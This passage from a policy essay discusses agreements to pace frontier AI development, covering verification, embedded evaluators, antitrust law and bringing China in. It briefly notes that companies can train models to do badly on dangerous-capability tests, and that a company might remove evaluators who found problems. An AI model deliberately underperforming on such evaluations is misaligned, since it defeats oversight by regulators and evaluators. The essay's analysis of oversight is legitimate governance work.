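But the example shows why a slowdown lasting several generations would need more than one company's promise. A company that waited alone could lose its lead to an American rival long before China caught up. If every American company waited, their positions relative to each other would stay roughly the same, but the US lead over China would shrink. A longer delay would eventually require China to slow down too, either by choice or because export controls were strict enough to force it.

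On December 7, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported that Amodei would support a full pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China, and that he warned against the United States delaying alone. His condition commits Anthropic to very little for now, because nobody has the tools to verify such a freeze.

### Measuring and checking the pace

A pacing agreement has to define what it limits. Perplexity is easy to calculate but can miss dangerous abilities. Tests of hacking or AI research measure those abilities more directly, but companies can train models to do badly on them, and the tests soon become too easy. A limit on compute would be simpler for inspectors to check, but better algorithms would let companies build stronger models within the same limit, so regulators would have to keep lowering it. Using several measures together would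 make cheating harder but would also lead to more disputes about whether a company had crossed the line.

Someone then has to see what the companies are doing before they release a model, which is the purpose of embedded evaluators. Tests of a finished product would miss a company secretly using a forbidden model to develop the next one, but an evaluator who could see training runs and internal use might notice. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, detecting such violations sooner makes pacing easier to sustain.

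Karpf doubts that evaluators without legal power could do the job. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the people at the next desk may apply for a job there. If the company's own funders pay evaluators enough to prevent this, the evaluators are no longer very independent. He compares the arrangement to Enron's with its accounting firm, Arthur Andersen, which failed to stop the fraud there. He also cites the writer SE Gyges, who argues that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it.

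The objection about pay may be too strong, since government bank supervisors also tend to earn less than bankers. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Evaluators invited by a company can reveal a lot while relations are good, but the company would be most tempted to remove them when they found something that threatened an important release. A law could prevent this by guaranteeing their access, paying them from public funds and requiring them to report violations to a regulator. The evaluators in the SAFE AI Act would come from the government.

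### Antitrust law

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and an agreement to delay new models could look like such a restriction. The delay might also help the companies at their customers' expense, because each could keep charging high prices for its current model without worrying that a rival would soon release a better one.

Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and want the companies to hold safety talks under a different structure. The companies can probably share methods for testing models with little legal risk, but a joint decision about when to release them is much closer to what antitrust law forbids.

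Congress could avoid much of the problem by setting the pace itself. If a law made every frontier company wait 60 days, none would need to make a deal with its rivals. The regulator could also hear from customers and smaller developers before choosing the length of the wait. A law would take the decision away from the companies, as Karpf wants, though they would still lobby over the details.

### Bringing China in

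China would have to believe that a pacing agreement was not simply a way to keep it behind. If both countries froze development at current levels, the United States would keep its lead until the freeze ended. Beijing might accept this if it was worried enough about losing control of AI, or if it got something in return, such as access to more chips. But extra chips would help China race if the agreement collapsed, and Amodei wants to keep export controls in place during the talks.

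A limit on AI ability could be easier to accept than a freeze. If both countries stopped at the same level, Chinese developers could continue until they reached it. American companies would have to let them catch up, as the leader does in the basic theory of pacing. Politicians who regard the lead itself as a source of safety would be very hard to persuade.

Verification would be harder between the two countries than within one. Anyone can download and test an open-weight Chinese model, but foreigners cannot see what DeepSeek or Alibaba is using internally. Chinese officials have the same problem with OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither government is likely to give the other's inspectors the same access as employees at its best laboratories, because the inspectors could learn how to copy the models. An agreement would therefore need inspectors whom both countries trusted, or equipment that could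 check whether a data centre was keeping to the limit without revealing how its models worked.
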